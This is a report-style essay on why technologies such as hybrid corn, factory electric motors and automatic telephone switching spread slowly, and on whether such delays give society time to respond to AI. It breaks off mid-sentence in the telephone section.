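# Why institutions take longer than expected to adopt new technology, and whether that gives society time to respond to AI

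## What the argument claims and how the spread of a technology is measured

The gradualism argument holds that society will have time to respond to artificial intelligence (AI). The argument has three steps. First, people and organisations take up powerful technologies slowly, over years or decades. Second, a technology changes work, markets and public safety only as people use it, so its effects arrive at the pace of use. Third, governments, firms and households can therefore watch the effects build and respond before they grow large. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk on his joint work with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades for similar reasons.

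One step of the argument can be true while another is false. A technology might spread slowly and still do great damage in the hands of its first few users, or legislatures might move even more slowly than the technology spreads. The claim that adoption is slow has the most evidence, but nobody can judge it without a way to measure how fast a technology spreads. Economists have worked on that problem since the 1950s, and much of their method comes from a study of seed corn.

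### From invention to diffusion

To make hybrid corn seed, breeders self-pollinate corn plants for four or more years to get pure "inbred" lines, then cross unrelated lines. The inbred lines are weak and low-yielding, but crossing them restores the plant's vigour, and some crosses clearly outyield ordinary corn. Zvi Griliches (1957) traced the seed from the laboratory to the farm in *Hybrid Corn*, his doctoral thesis at the University of Chicago. Each term below has an example from his account.

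Invention is the creation of a new technical method or capability. For hybrid corn, the decisive invention came in 1918, when Donald Jones of the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station proposed the double cross, a cross between two crosses, which solved the problem of producing the seed commercially. Innovation turns an invention into a product that people can use. Henry A. Wallace founded the first company devoted entirely to hybrid seed corn in 1926, but it didn't bring out a hybrid that lasted more than a few years until 1931. Deployment makes a product available, whether or not anyone uses it. The Iowa and Indiana experiment stations began distributing their hybrids in commercial quantities in 1933. Adoption is one farmer's decision to plant hybrid seed. Diffusion is the spread of use through a population, along with the changes in work, firms and law that use requires. In Iowa,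 hybrids went from 6 per cent of corn acreage in 1935 to 90 per cent in 1940.

Hybrid corn took 22 years to go from Jones's proposal to near-saturation in Iowa, and 17 of those years passed before it covered even 6 per cent of the state's corn. Most of the delay came from turning the idea into seed worth buying. Once farmers could buy it, the change took about five years. Any estimate of how long society has to respond to a technology therefore has to state its starting point, which in this case changes the answer fourfold.

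Two more measures matter throughout this report. The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given place or organisation. Intensity of use is how much adopters use the technology. Griliches (1960) pointed out in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that almost no farmer planted all his corn with hybrids in the first year he tried them. A survey that counted farmers would therefore have shown much wider adoption than one that counted acres.

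### The S-curve

Plot the share of acreage under hybrids against time and the line looks like a stretched S: slow at first, then steep, then flat as it nears a limit. Griliches fitted an equation to it, the logistic curve:

P = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

P is the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed, t is time in years, and K is the ceiling, the percentage at which use levels off. The rate b sets how steeply the curve climbs, and the constant a shifts the whole curve earlier or later. The curve never reaches zero, so it has no natural beginning. Griliches therefore defined its starting point, or "origin", as the date when an area reached 10 per cent of its ceiling. He judged that by then the seed had passed the experimental stage and farmers could buy it in quantity.

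P grows at a rate of bP(1 − P/K), so growth depends on how far the technology has already spread and how much room remains. Growth is slow early on, when there are few users, and slow again late on, when few non-users are left. It is fastest when P is half the ceiling, K. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling takes about 4.4 divided by b.

Griliches fitted the curve to 31 states. Iowa, in the heart of the Corn Belt, had the highest rate. Alabama had half that rate and started twelve years later. The first three rows below are his estimates, and the rest are calculated from them.

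| | Iowa | Alabama |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling (K) | 100% of corn acreage | 80% of corn acreage |
| Rate (b) | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| Date at 10% of ceiling | 1935.7 | 1947.8 |
| Date at 50% of ceiling | 1937.8 | 1952.2 |
| Date at 90% of ceiling | 1940.0 | 1956.5 |
| Years from 10% to 90% | 4.3 | 8.6 |

The curve fits the data well. For Iowa, it gives 5 per cent for 1935 and 90 per cent for 1940, and the recorded figures were 6 and 90. Still, Griliches treated the curve as a summary device, somewhat more sophisticated than an average, and warned readers to take his very high correlations with a grain of salt. He later described time in the equation as "essentially exogenous", meaning that adoption in the formula changes with the date, without any account of what causes people to adopt.

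The curve can also mislead when it is fitted to a technology that is still spreading. Griliches chose the ceiling K by eye, plotting the data on special graph paper and adjusting K until the points fell on a straight line. This worked because the spread was nearly complete in most states. In the early years, P is tiny compared with K, and the formula is roughly exponential growth, K·e^(a + bt). K and e^a then appear only as a product, so early data cannot distinguish a technology heading for 80 per cent of the market from one heading for 8 per cent.

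The ceiling, K, can also move. For hybrid corn it shifted with better hybrids and changes in the market for corn, though total corn acreage capped it. A general-purpose technology has no such cap. In the 1990s, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave that term its usual meaning of a technology, such as the steam engine or the electric motor, that has uses across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. For these technologies, K keeps rising as they spread. Users also have to spend heavily on redesign and training before they see much return, which can make measured productivity dip before it rises (the "productivity J-curve").

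### Why Alabama was later and slower than Iowa

Griliches showed that most of Alabama's twelve-year lag at the start came from a lack of suitable seed rather than from farmers' caution. A hybrid bred for Iowa's growing season did badly in Alabama, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region. For this reason he called hybrid corn the invention of a method of inventing. Southern farmers had no satisfactory hybrids to buy before the mid-1940s.

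Seed companies first entered areas where corn was densely planted, because they expected the most profit there. In the Corn Belt, salesmen who visited farmers individually sold almost 90 per cent of the seed. In the South, where farms were scattered and corn plots small, such visits cost too much, and farmers had to buy seed at a store. Southern experiment stations also produced little of use until the mid-1940s, while those in Minnesota and Wisconsin had started early and did more than the size of their corn crop would suggest.

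Griliches explains the slower climb after the start by how much farmers themselves stood to profit. Hybrids raised yields by roughly 15 to 20 per cent nearly everywhere, so the gain per acre was larger where yields were already high. Iowa farmers had high yields and also grew more acres of corn per farm. Larger gains were also quicker to notice despite year-to-year changes in the weather. Across states and smaller districts, yield and corn acreage per farm together accounted for between 57 and 69 per cent of the variation in the rate of uptake, depending on how he set up the calculation. Low average profit also explained the lower ceilings, since some farmers on the poorest land would have lost money by switching.

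This evidence favours economics over habit or temperament less decisively than the numbers suggest. Griliches conceded that poor corn and poor people went together in the United States, and that it was very hard to tell which had slowed the spread of hybrids. His best counterexample to the explanation based on farmers' poverty was the western edge of the Corn Belt, where uptake was slow even though farmers were not poor, and yields were low and erratic.

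Edwin Mansfield extended the approach from farms to large firms in 1961, following twelve innovations in coal, iron and steel, brewing and railroads. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo write in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* that most of these innovations required a substantial purchase of new equipment. A firm was more likely to adopt an innovation as more of its competitors did and as the expected profit rose, and less likely if the outlay was large. This kind of imitation is enough to produce an S-curve. Speeds varied widely. Half the major pig-iron producers took about 15 years to install the by-product coke oven, while half the major coal producers had the continuous mining machine in about three.

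The rural sociologist Everett Rogers asked which individuals adopt a technology first. His *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) sorted adopters by date into innovators (the first 2.5 per cent), early adopters (the next 13.5), the early majority (34), the late majority (34) and laggards (the last 16). Rogers set these percentages by cutting a bell curve at its average and at one and two standard deviations. They are therefore true by definition and don't measure how long adoption takes, though people often quote them as findings.

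### Two centuries of adoption lags

Corn and coke ovens are single cases, which can be chosen to suit an argument. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) uses a broader sample of 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, telephones, electricity, cars and the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

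Nobody recorded most of these arrival dates, so the two economists inferred them. In their model, use of a technology grows fast just after it reaches a country and then settles towards a steady trend, so a country whose curve is still bending sharply must have received it recently. For steam and motor merchant ships, this method puts adoption at 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The method does not always work, and Comin and Hobijn (2008), in a draft of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, discarded 394 of their 1,278 country-technology pairs because the estimate placed adoption more than ten years before the technology existed.

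The draft gave a slightly higher average of 47 years, with a median of 35 and a standard deviation of 39. Differences between technologies mattered about three times as much as differences between countries. On average, a technology invented ten years later than another took 4.3 fewer years to reach countries. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the data, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. Adoption sped up at nearly the same rate before and after 1950, so the trend began long before computers.

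That trend is a problem for a gradualist who wants to apply the 45-year average to AI, but the trend is probably somewhat overstated. The data end in 2003 and the researchers date the internet to 1983, so no country could show a lag of more than 20 years for it. The average therefore leaves out countries that adopted it very late. The trend also has large exceptions. In the extended data of Fink and colleagues, which cover 31 technologies, kidney transplants and solar cells both date from 1954, but the average lag is 14 years for the transplants and 56 for solar power.

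A more basic limit is that these lags are measured between countries. A technology counts as having arrived once someone in the country uses it in earnest, so the national lag can be short even if the average hospital or factory takes a long time to adopt it.

### Arrival and intensity of use

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) studied what happens after a technology arrives in a country. They compared 25 technologies in 139 countries and separated two effects on each country's adoption curve. A delay in arrival shifts the curve sideways, while weaker use lowers it, even in the long run.

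Countries have converged in how soon they adopt new technologies but diverged in how intensively they use them. The adoption lag averaged 42 years, and for each later year of invention it shrank by 1.06 per cent outside the West and 0.76 per cent within it. Intensity of use outside the West averaged 47 per cent of the Western level, and the gap grew by about half a per cent with each later year of invention. Mechanical spindles took 130 years on average to reach a country, but the average country then used them at about 83 per cent of the Western level. The internet took six years, and the average country used it at about 47 per cent of the Western level.

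Comin and Mestieri then fed both trends into a model of economic growth. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, and the model reproduced about three quarters of the increase from the diffusion patterns. Much of the widening came from late arrival of technologies in the nineteenth century and from less intensive use in the twentieth. This is the best long-run evidence for the gradualist's claim that effects come with use, since countries that got technologies early but did not use them intensively were still left far behind. But the evidence covers only average incomes, so it would not reveal a harm that needs only a handful of users.

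Measuring how much each person uses a technology also weakens the S-curve as a general law. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies no longer follow the logistic path when this intensity of use is included. The S-curve describes the share of people who have started using a technology, but use per person has no fixed ceiling and can keep growing for decades after nearly everyone has started.

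The choice of measure can reverse a result. Fink and colleagues report that poorer countries have caught up on the newest technologies and now use fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks at 135 per cent of the intensity of advanced economies. But they measure 4G use by counting the people who live within reach of a network. This measures deployment and doesn't show how many of those people own a 4G phone or how much they do with it.

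### Longer than who expected?

Most people would consider a lag of 45 years long, but showing that it was longer than expected requires comparing what happened with a forecast written beforehand that named an event and a date. Later recollections are not enough, because people who know the outcome tend to misremember what they used to think.

There is such a forecast for hybrid corn. In March 1925 Wallace wrote in the magazine *Prairie Farmer* that no company, farmer or experiment station yet had inbred seed for sale, but that he was certain the revolution in corn breeding would come within 10 or 15 years. Iowa reached 10 per cent about eleven years later and 90 per cent after fifteen. The change took 22 years from its invention, yet in Iowa it happened when Wallace predicted. In Alabama it had barely begun by his deadline. A single correct forecast is limited evidence, and Wallace was in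 a good position to make this one come true because he founded his seed company the year after he made it.

The planning fallacy is a well-known reason to expect misses in the other direction. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave this name in 1979 to people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested it in 1994 on 37 students who were finishing their honours theses. The students' realistic forecasts averaged 34 days, but they took an average of 55. Only about 30 per cent finished by the date they had given. Even their forecasts for the case where everything went as badly as it possibly could averaged only 49 days.

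The experiment supports applying the planning fallacy to only part of the history of technology. The fallacy may well apply to an engineer who promises a product, or to a manager who schedules the installation of a new system. But in the same series of studies, people did not underestimate how long *other* people's tasks would take, so there is no particular reason to think that an outside observer will be too optimistic about how fast a million farmers change their seed.

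The saying people most often cite here is Amara's law, which holds that we overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, a longtime president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. The evidence for it is thin. Amara did not derive it from a collection of forecasts and outcomes. It also does not specify how long the short run or the long run is, so it fits a technology that disappoints for ten years or for forty.

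## Electric motors in American factories, 1880s to 1929

Economists who study general-purpose technologies have long treated the electrification of factories as their model case, as the economic historians Paul David and Gavin Wright point out in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003). The best-known account is David's earlier essay *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which compares electrification with the slow returns from computers. (A dynamo is an electric generator.) A manufacturer probably first ran machinery from an electric motor in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. Motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove American factory machines in 1899, but 78 per cent in 1929.

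Everyone agrees that factories took more than 40 years to switch to electric motors, but they disagree about why, and the cause matters for the gradualism argument. If habit held manufacturers back, it will probably slow the next technology too. If they were waiting for better prices, the delay could end as soon as prices changed.

### From line shafts to unit drive

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructed the factory floor from the engineering journals of the time. In a steam-powered factory, one engine drove all the machines through iron or steel "line shafts", usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the line shafts to shorter countershafts, and more belts ran from the countershafts to the machines. Machines therefore had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.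 The whole network turned from morning to night even if only a few machines were in use, and turning the shafting alone took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. A broken shaft stopped a whole room, and a broken engine could stop the factory. Belts passed between floors through holes in the ceiling, which could also let fire spread.

The first manufacturers to use large motors put them where the steam engine had been and left the shafts and belts alone. In 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut. The current came from a dam upriver, so the owners got cheap water power from a distance, but nothing changed on the factory floor. A few plants ran this way for a very long time, including a shoe factory in Maine that kept its motor-driven line shafts until 1962.

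Under group drive, each group of related machines had its own motor and its own short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, probably had the first large installation. By 1892 it had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting, spread over perhaps 40 shops. Managers could now shut down one department while the others worked, or run one at night without turning every shaft in the plant. A breakdown stopped only one group of machines. Walls and floors no longer needed holes for belts, so many firms paid less for fire insurance. Architects could also choose layouts that would have been awkward to serve with belts from a central shaft. The Keating Wheel Company's 1897 factory in Middletown, Connecticut, had six wings at right angles to the main building.

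Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But fuel for power was only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of making a product, so the saving lowered total costs by less than 1 per cent, too little to justify rebuilding a factory.

Unit drive gave every machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. Managers could then place machines in the order of the work, so that material went from one to the next without doubling back. With the belts gone, overhead cranes could travel anywhere in the plant and workers had better light. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafting, which made lighter, single-storey buildings practical. A failed motor stopped only one machine, and machines ran at a steadier speed without long belts that could slip. A growing firm could add a wing without rehanging shafts or halting production.

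The gains from this were larger. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports in 1901 and found that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. S. M. Vauclain, who ran the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts. These reports probably overstate the benefits, since they came from firms that had chosen to convert and were pleased with the result. But they show why the large gains depended on unit drive. Most of the extra output came from being able to move the machines, and any remaining shaft limited where they could go.

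Unit drive also cost more to install. Each motor had to be strong enough for its own machine's heaviest load, whereas the machines in a group rarely all needed full power at once. Together, the individual motors often had five to seven times the capacity of a single motor that could drive the same machines as a group. A 1923 study of Japanese spinning mills, which David and Wright cite, put the extra installation cost at 10 to 27 per cent. In the 1890s most engineers advised against individual motors for all but the largest machines.

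### Electricity's share and productivity

The table compares Devine's figures for electricity's share of the power that drove factory machinery with David and Wright's figures for total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. David and Wright also give electricity's share, at just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929, almost the same as Devine's figures.

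| Period | Electricity's share of factory drive, start to end | Growth of manufacturing TFP per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | under 5% to 25% | 0.7% (average for 1889–1909) |
| 1909–1919 | 25% to 53% | 0.2% |
| 1919–1929 | 53% to 78% | 5.3% |

The middle row is surprising because electricity's share rose by about 28 percentage points between 1909 and 1919, slightly more than in the following decade, yet TFP hardly grew. From 1919 to 1929, TFP grew by 5.3 per cent a year, enough to get about two thirds more output from the same inputs after ten years.

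Part of the explanation is that the share measures horsepower and does not distinguish group drive from unit drive. Under group drive, firms often just added motors to their existing equipment, which increased their capital without changing how they worked. Output per unit of capital in manufacturing fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then rose by about half in the 1920s. Nobody at the time collected comprehensive figures on which kind of drive factories used. Devine inferred from debates in engineering societies, the design of machine tools and the spread of purchased power that unit drive became the most common form only after the First World War. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, and it cannot date the change to a particular year.

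The productivity surge was broad, with growth accelerating in 13 of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries. Output per unit of capital rose more where electrification went further. Manufacturers took more than four decades to electrify, but the jump in productivity came within one decade, and anyone watching the productivity statistics for a warning would have seen almost nothing as late as 1919. This timing is a problem for gradualists who expect to see effects build up and respond in time.

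Electric motors caused only part of the faster productivity growth in American manufacturing in the 1920s. David and Wright also credit Henry Ford's assembly methods, which spread quickly in that decade, and changes in how firms hired and kept workers. Their comparison with Britain supports this. British factories adopted electric power in the same way, somewhat later, and output per unit of capital also rose in every group of manufacturing industries. But total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9 per cent a year from 1924 to 1937, up from 0.6 per cent before 1914. David and Wright suggest that American firms had more experience of managing high-wage labour and could hire from a growing supply of high-school graduates, while Britain let apprenticeship decline and did little to replace it.

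By 1904 most observers believed unit drive would eventually power nearly all large machine tools, and the engineer G. S. Dunn was "perfectly confident" that even very small machines would soon have their own motors. In the same discussion F. B. Duncan warned that there would be no permanent advance until manufacturers completely redesigned their machine tools around the motor. Twenty-two years later F. H. Penney of General Electric still found it difficult to say which system was better without knowing the details of a plant, though he believed individual motors predominated in new installations. Dunn gave no date, so his forecast can't be scored precisely, but the change took about two decades for large machines alone. Duncan understood the delay better because he recognized that the machTools themselves had to be redesigned first.

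### Why owners kept their old plants

David's explanation for the slow pace before the 1920s is that replacing factories that still worked did not pay. The money an owner had spent on a steam engine and shafting was gone whether he kept them or not. To justify scrapping them, the new plant had to save enough in yearly running costs to cover its entire purchase price. In symbols, the owner gains by replacing a working plant only if

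C_old − C_new > (r + δ) × K

C_old and C_new are the yearly costs of running the old and new plants at the same output, K is the price of the new plant, r is the interest rate, and δ is the share of its value that the new plant loses each year. As a hypothetical example, if the new plant costs $100,000, interest is 5 per cent and the plant loses 5 per cent of its value a year, the owner should convert only if doing so saves more than $10,000 a year.

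Motor drive is much easier to justify when an owner has to build a factory anyway. He must pay for one plant or the other, so the savings only have to cover the difference in price between them. This fits the experience of the electric utilities, which had less success selling motor drive to firms that already generated their own electricity than to firms that were building new plants. Devine also says that few manufacturers would write off installed equipment early.

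The other causes that David and Wright add each make the condition easier to meet. Cheaper power lowered C_new. Regional utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms after 1914 to 1917, partly because large steam turbines and long-distance transmission made central generation cheaper. Regulation of utilities also shifted largely from town governments to the states, which made it easier to raise capital for regional networks. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64 per cent of their motor capacity, but by 1919 they bought it for 57 per cent. Small firms that had rented a share of a landlord's line shaft along with their floor space could now buy current directly. Some utilities also did part of the redesign. From 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation work for free.

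Higher wages raised C_old by more than C_new, because a factory with unit drive needed less labour for the same output. Immigration from Europe averaged more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914. The First World War interrupted it, and Congress then ended mass immigration in the early 1920s. Relative to the general price level, industrial workers earned 50 to 70 per cent more per hour after 1920 than they had a decade earlier. Firms became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright argue that this suited electrified plants, where one unreliable worker could interrupt the flow of production.

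Finally, firms in the 1920s were investing heavily in new plants, so more of them faced the lower hurdle. The war may have postponed some of this investment. In Japan, where the war interrupted the process less, manufacturing TFP growth rose more evenly, from 2.2 per cent a year in 1908–1920 to 4.3 per cent in the 1920s. David and Wright therefore suspect that wartime conditions delayed unit drive in the United States and left more room to catch up afterwards.

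All of these changes came within about ten years and affected the whole country, so national figures cannot show how much each contributed.

### Inertia or rational waiting

Many readers see electrification as a case of structural inertia, the tendency of organisations to change their core routines more slowly than their surroundings, and they are partly right. Until the 1890s most manufacturers thought of electricity as a way to bring power to a factory. Engineers such as H. C. Spaulding, writing in 1891, had to argue that it was also the best way to distribute power inside one. David and Wright say that firms had to change how they defined and organised tasks, and that such changes are prone to delay.

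But calculations from the same year show that steam was still usually cheaper for factories that used a lot of power, so even a manager with no attachment to steam would have kept his engine. Slow adoption alone is therefore poor evidence of inertia. The clearest example comes from farming.

American farmers replaced horses with tractors between about 1910 and 1960. Earlier researchers mostly concluded that farmers had switched too slowly. Sally Clarke, for example, estimated in 1991 that for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, there was another who should have bought one. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri (2014) asked whether the delay could be explained without "frictions", which are obstacles such as ignorance, lack of credit or resistance to change. In their model, which has no frictions, farmers can rent tractors, horses and land freely, and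 each year they choose the mix of these and labour that gives the most profit at that year's prices.

The cost of using a durable good for a year is not its purchase price. In the model it is

q_t = p_t − (1 − δ) × p_(t+1) / (1 + r)

The good costs p_t this year. Wear removes a fraction δ of it, and the rest is worth next year's price, p_(t+1), discounted by the interest rate r. If buyers expect the price to fall, q_t, the cost of using the good for the year, rises because what they buy today will soon be worth less. The same happens if next year's tractor will be better for the same money. In both cases, a farmer has a financial reason to put off buying.

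The average real price of a tractor was fairly flat after 1920, which is why farmers' reluctance in the 1920s looked like a mistake, but the study's index of tractor quality more than doubled by 1955. Wages also mattered, because horses took more labour to work with. Real farm wages stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934, and doubled in the 1940s, when tractors spread fastest. With actual prices, wages and quality, the model tracks the number of tractors closely, including the S-curve. It predicts about 30 per cent too few tractors in the late 1950s if wages are held at their 1910 level, and falls far short in every decade if quality is held at its 1910 level. On this account, ignoring the improvement in tractors leads to the wrong conclusion that farmers were slow to adopt them.

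The model's fit is less impressive than it first looks, because Manuelli and Seshadri estimated how easily tractors replace horses from the same history that the model reproduces, and chose other parameters to match the data in 1910 and 1960. Its match to farm employment and land prices, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.67, is more persuasive because they did not fit the model to those data. However, horses disappear faster in the model after 1940 than they did on real farms. The model also takes tractor quality as given, so it cannot rule out frictions in the firms that designed tractors. It shows that a slow S-curve can arise without frictions, but not that there were none. Manuelli and Seshadri call it an open question how far the result generalises.

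*Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) traces part of the tractor's delay to early models that could do only some field jobs. Early electric motors had similar limits, and factory owners who waited got better equipment, as farmers did. In 1901 manufacturers did not generally build machine tools for direct connection to a motor, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their range. Alternating-current motors were cheaper and simpler than direct-current motors, but operators could not easily vary their speed. That mattered less as factories moved to specialised machines that ran at nearly constant speed. A textbook of 1928 still described the built-in motor as a trend.

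Owners' investment decisions would help show whether they were waiting rationally or held back by habit. If they were waiting rationally, they would have installed unit drive in new factories long before they removed the shafts from old ones, and they would have converted quickly once power became cheap or labour expensive. If habit was the obstacle, established firms would have kept building shaft-driven factories after unit drive became the cheaper choice, and they would have responded only slowly to a fall in electricity prices.

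New factories did adopt electric drive first, which favours waiting as an explanation, but the evidence is ambiguous because a new factory often has a new owner, with neither old equipment nor old habits. The same ambiguity applies to Japan, where the change to electric power was more complete by 1930 than in the United States. Many small Japanese workshops went straight from hand tools to electric motors, so they had no steam engines to write off and no steam-age routines to unlearn. An established firm that expands is a better test. The historian E. B. Kapstein studied one, the Scovill Manufacturing Company of Waterbury, Connecticut, and argued that it switched to unit drive mainly because shafts were limiting its growth. Scovill appears to be an old firm that responded to its interests, but it is only one example.

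Later econometric work gives better evidence on how fast firms responded to cheap power. In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) used data on industries within American counties from 1890 to 1940. They expected cheap electricity to help most in industries that had used a lot of energy before electrification, in counties near an early hydroelectric plant. There, labour productivity rose quickly and stayed higher, and firms changed their production processes relatively quickly too. Fiszbein and colleagues contrast this with the established account of delayed gains. The finding counts against inertia as the main cause of delay, since firms with access to cheap power reorganised without waiting for a new generation of managers. It contradicts David and Wright less directly, because it concerns output per worker, and firms also invested in more capital per worker.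 The extra capital can raise labour productivity while TFP, which counts that capital as an input, stays flat.

*Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) uses newly collected records of individual establishments in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926. Manufacturers who electrified increased their productivity and output relative to those who did not. But the firms with the most to gain had the best reason to convert first, so the others might have gained much less and did not necessarily miss an opportunity. To show inertia, a researcher would need to find factories that had equipment of the same age and faced the same power prices and wages as the ones that converted, but whose owners kept their shafts.

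## Automatic telephone switching at AT&T, 1880s to 1978

It is hard to tell whether factory owners delayed out of habit or were sensibly waiting, because there were thousands of them, facing different prices and with equipment of different ages. The American telephone network is a simpler case because one company, AT&T (American Telephone and Telegraph), ran most of it from the 1880s to the 1980s through regional subsidiaries. AT&T had plenty of capital, knew about automatic switching early on and made its own equipment, but it still took nearly a century to automate the narrow task of call switching, connecting one caller's line to another's. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used company archives, newspapers and census records to find out why.

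Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented mechanical switching in March 1889, reportedly after the local operator, who was married to a competitor, had been redirecting his calls. In the version AT&T later used, turning a dial sent electrical pulses down the line, which moved selectors at the exchange until they completed the circuit. AT&T began experimenting with automatic equipment in 1902 but installed its first dial telephones only in November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It converted its last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, on 4 June 1978. The adoption lag was therefore 30 years, and diffusion through the company's network took another 59.

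The operator numbers in the table come from a companion study of the labour market, *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024). The last column covers city workers whose occupation is known.

| Year | AT&T telephones on dial | Operators in the telephone industry | Operators' share of the industry's workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | almost none | 73,000 | 54% |
| 1920 | almost none | 135,000 | 65% |
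| 1930 | 32% | 182,000 | 55% |
| 1940 | 60% | 153,000 | 55% |

There were more operators in 1930 than in 1920, although nearly a third of AT&T's telephones could by then make local calls without one. Telephone use was growing, so national employment figures did not show the job losses in the cities that AT&T had converted to automatic switching.

### The operator's other work

In a large exchange, an "A" operator watched for the light that meant a caller was waiting, then asked whom they wanted to call. Sometimes she could connect the call herself, but usually she passed it to a "B" operator, who rang the other telephone. At busy times an A operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour and a B operator 800 to 1,000. The A operator also monitored calls, timed them and wrote the tickets the company used for billing. Other operators looked up numbers, helped callers who had the wrong number, and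 set up long-distance connections.

Automatic switches connected calls but did none of the operators' other work, so AT&T had to find another way to do it. Clerks and other staff took over monitoring and billing. The company kept some operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies, and it needed new procedures for passing callers to them.

Numbering was a less obvious problem. In a city with several exchanges, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number, but a dial had only digits. AT&T assigned letters to the digits so that callers could dial a three-character code for the exchange, followed by the number. Feigenbaum and Gross think dial service might not have been feasible without this. The new numbers also required new directories, and every customer needed a new telephone with a dial.

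Converting an exchange to dial required new equipment and wiring, and sometimes a new building. Because manual and dial exchanges had to work together for decades, engineers designed semi-mechanical switchboards to pass calls between them. Managers had to recruit maintenance staff and also find operators for jobs that would disappear within months. Dial service replaced wages with capital costs, which changed the company's accounts. AT&T could not change its prices without the regulators' approval.

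Customers also had to learn to dial. Telephone companies taught them through newspapers, radio, film previews and in-person demonstrations, and some customers resented doing the operator's job. All this preparation usually took two or three years for each exchange. The conversion itself, called a "cutover", took a few minutes, usually at midnight on a Saturday. Technicians cut the wires to the manual switchboard and connected them to the new machine.

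### Why automating one task alone may not pay

Feigenbaum and Gross use a small model to explain how these connections between tasks can prevent automation. A firm has several activities, and each needs a task of its own plus one task that all of them share, such as call switching. The cost of an activity is

cost = 1 − ½α(s + t) − βm

Here s is 1 if the firm has automated the shared task and 0 if it has not, and t is defined the same way for the activity's own task. Automating either task saves ½α. m is 1 if both tasks use the same method, whether manual or automatic, and β is the amount the firm saves when they match.

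Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.20 and β is 0.15. If everything is manual, the activity costs 0.85. If the firm automates only the shared task, it saves 0.10 on that task but loses the 0.15 it gained from the match, so the cost rises to 0.90. If it automates both tasks, the cost falls to 0.65. Automating the shared task alone therefore raises costs whenever β is greater than ½α, even if the machine is free and does the task well in a laboratory. Automating everything may still save money, but the savings must cover the equipment for every task.

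Feigenbaum and Gross point out that hybrid corn had no such problem, because farmers could plant it without changing much else in their work. The US Internal Revenue Service was more like AT&T. When it replaced manual processing of tax returns in the 1960s, it also had to introduce a new system of taxpayer numbers and move work from local branches to central offices.

The model assumes that a match between tasks is valuable but doesn't measure how valuable it was to AT&T. Feigenbaum and Gross have evidence that the company reorganised. They compared telephone workforces in cities of up to 100,000 people before and after a cutover with those in cities that had not converted. The number of operators fell by more than a third, while clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers each increased in number by roughly 7 to 14 per cent. This shows that automation changed more than the operators'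 jobs, but it doesn't show that the need to reorganise caused the delay.

Poor equipment explains at least part of the delay in the first 30 years. AT&T's pilot systems of the early 1900s offered no real savings and no better service than operators. Mechanical switching didn't match operators' speed and accuracy until the late 1910s, so waiting until then was reasonable. The equipment and the company's procedures developed together, so the history of one firm can't show how many years of delay each cause added.

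### Why large cities came first

In 1917 AT&T's engineers advised the regional companies to install dial service in large cities with several exchanges and to keep operators in smaller cities with only one. Where dial service was installed, the engineers expected to need 70 to 80 per cent fewer operators.

Each regional company made its own decisions, so AT&T had no complete list of cutovers to dial service, but local newspapers nearly always reported them because readers had to know when to start dialling. Feigenbaum and Gross reviewed more than 26,000 newspaper pages from 1917 to 1940 and added an AT&T list of large cities. They found 688 cities with at least one cutover by April 1940 and matched as many as they could to census records for about 3,000 cities.

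Population predicted cutovers to dial far better than any other factor tested. By 1940, at least some dial service had reached 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in the sample, 79 per cent of the next 50, 31 per cent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 per cent of the rest. Cities where more young women already had jobs were no more likely to convert, which suggests that general labour shortages did not determine the order. AT&T's own demand for operators was a greater concern. An internal memo of 1930 warned that if growth continued, the company would need most of the young women in American cities within a few years.

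Feigenbaum and Gross explain the advantage of large cities by the number of possible connections. With Q subscribers, there are

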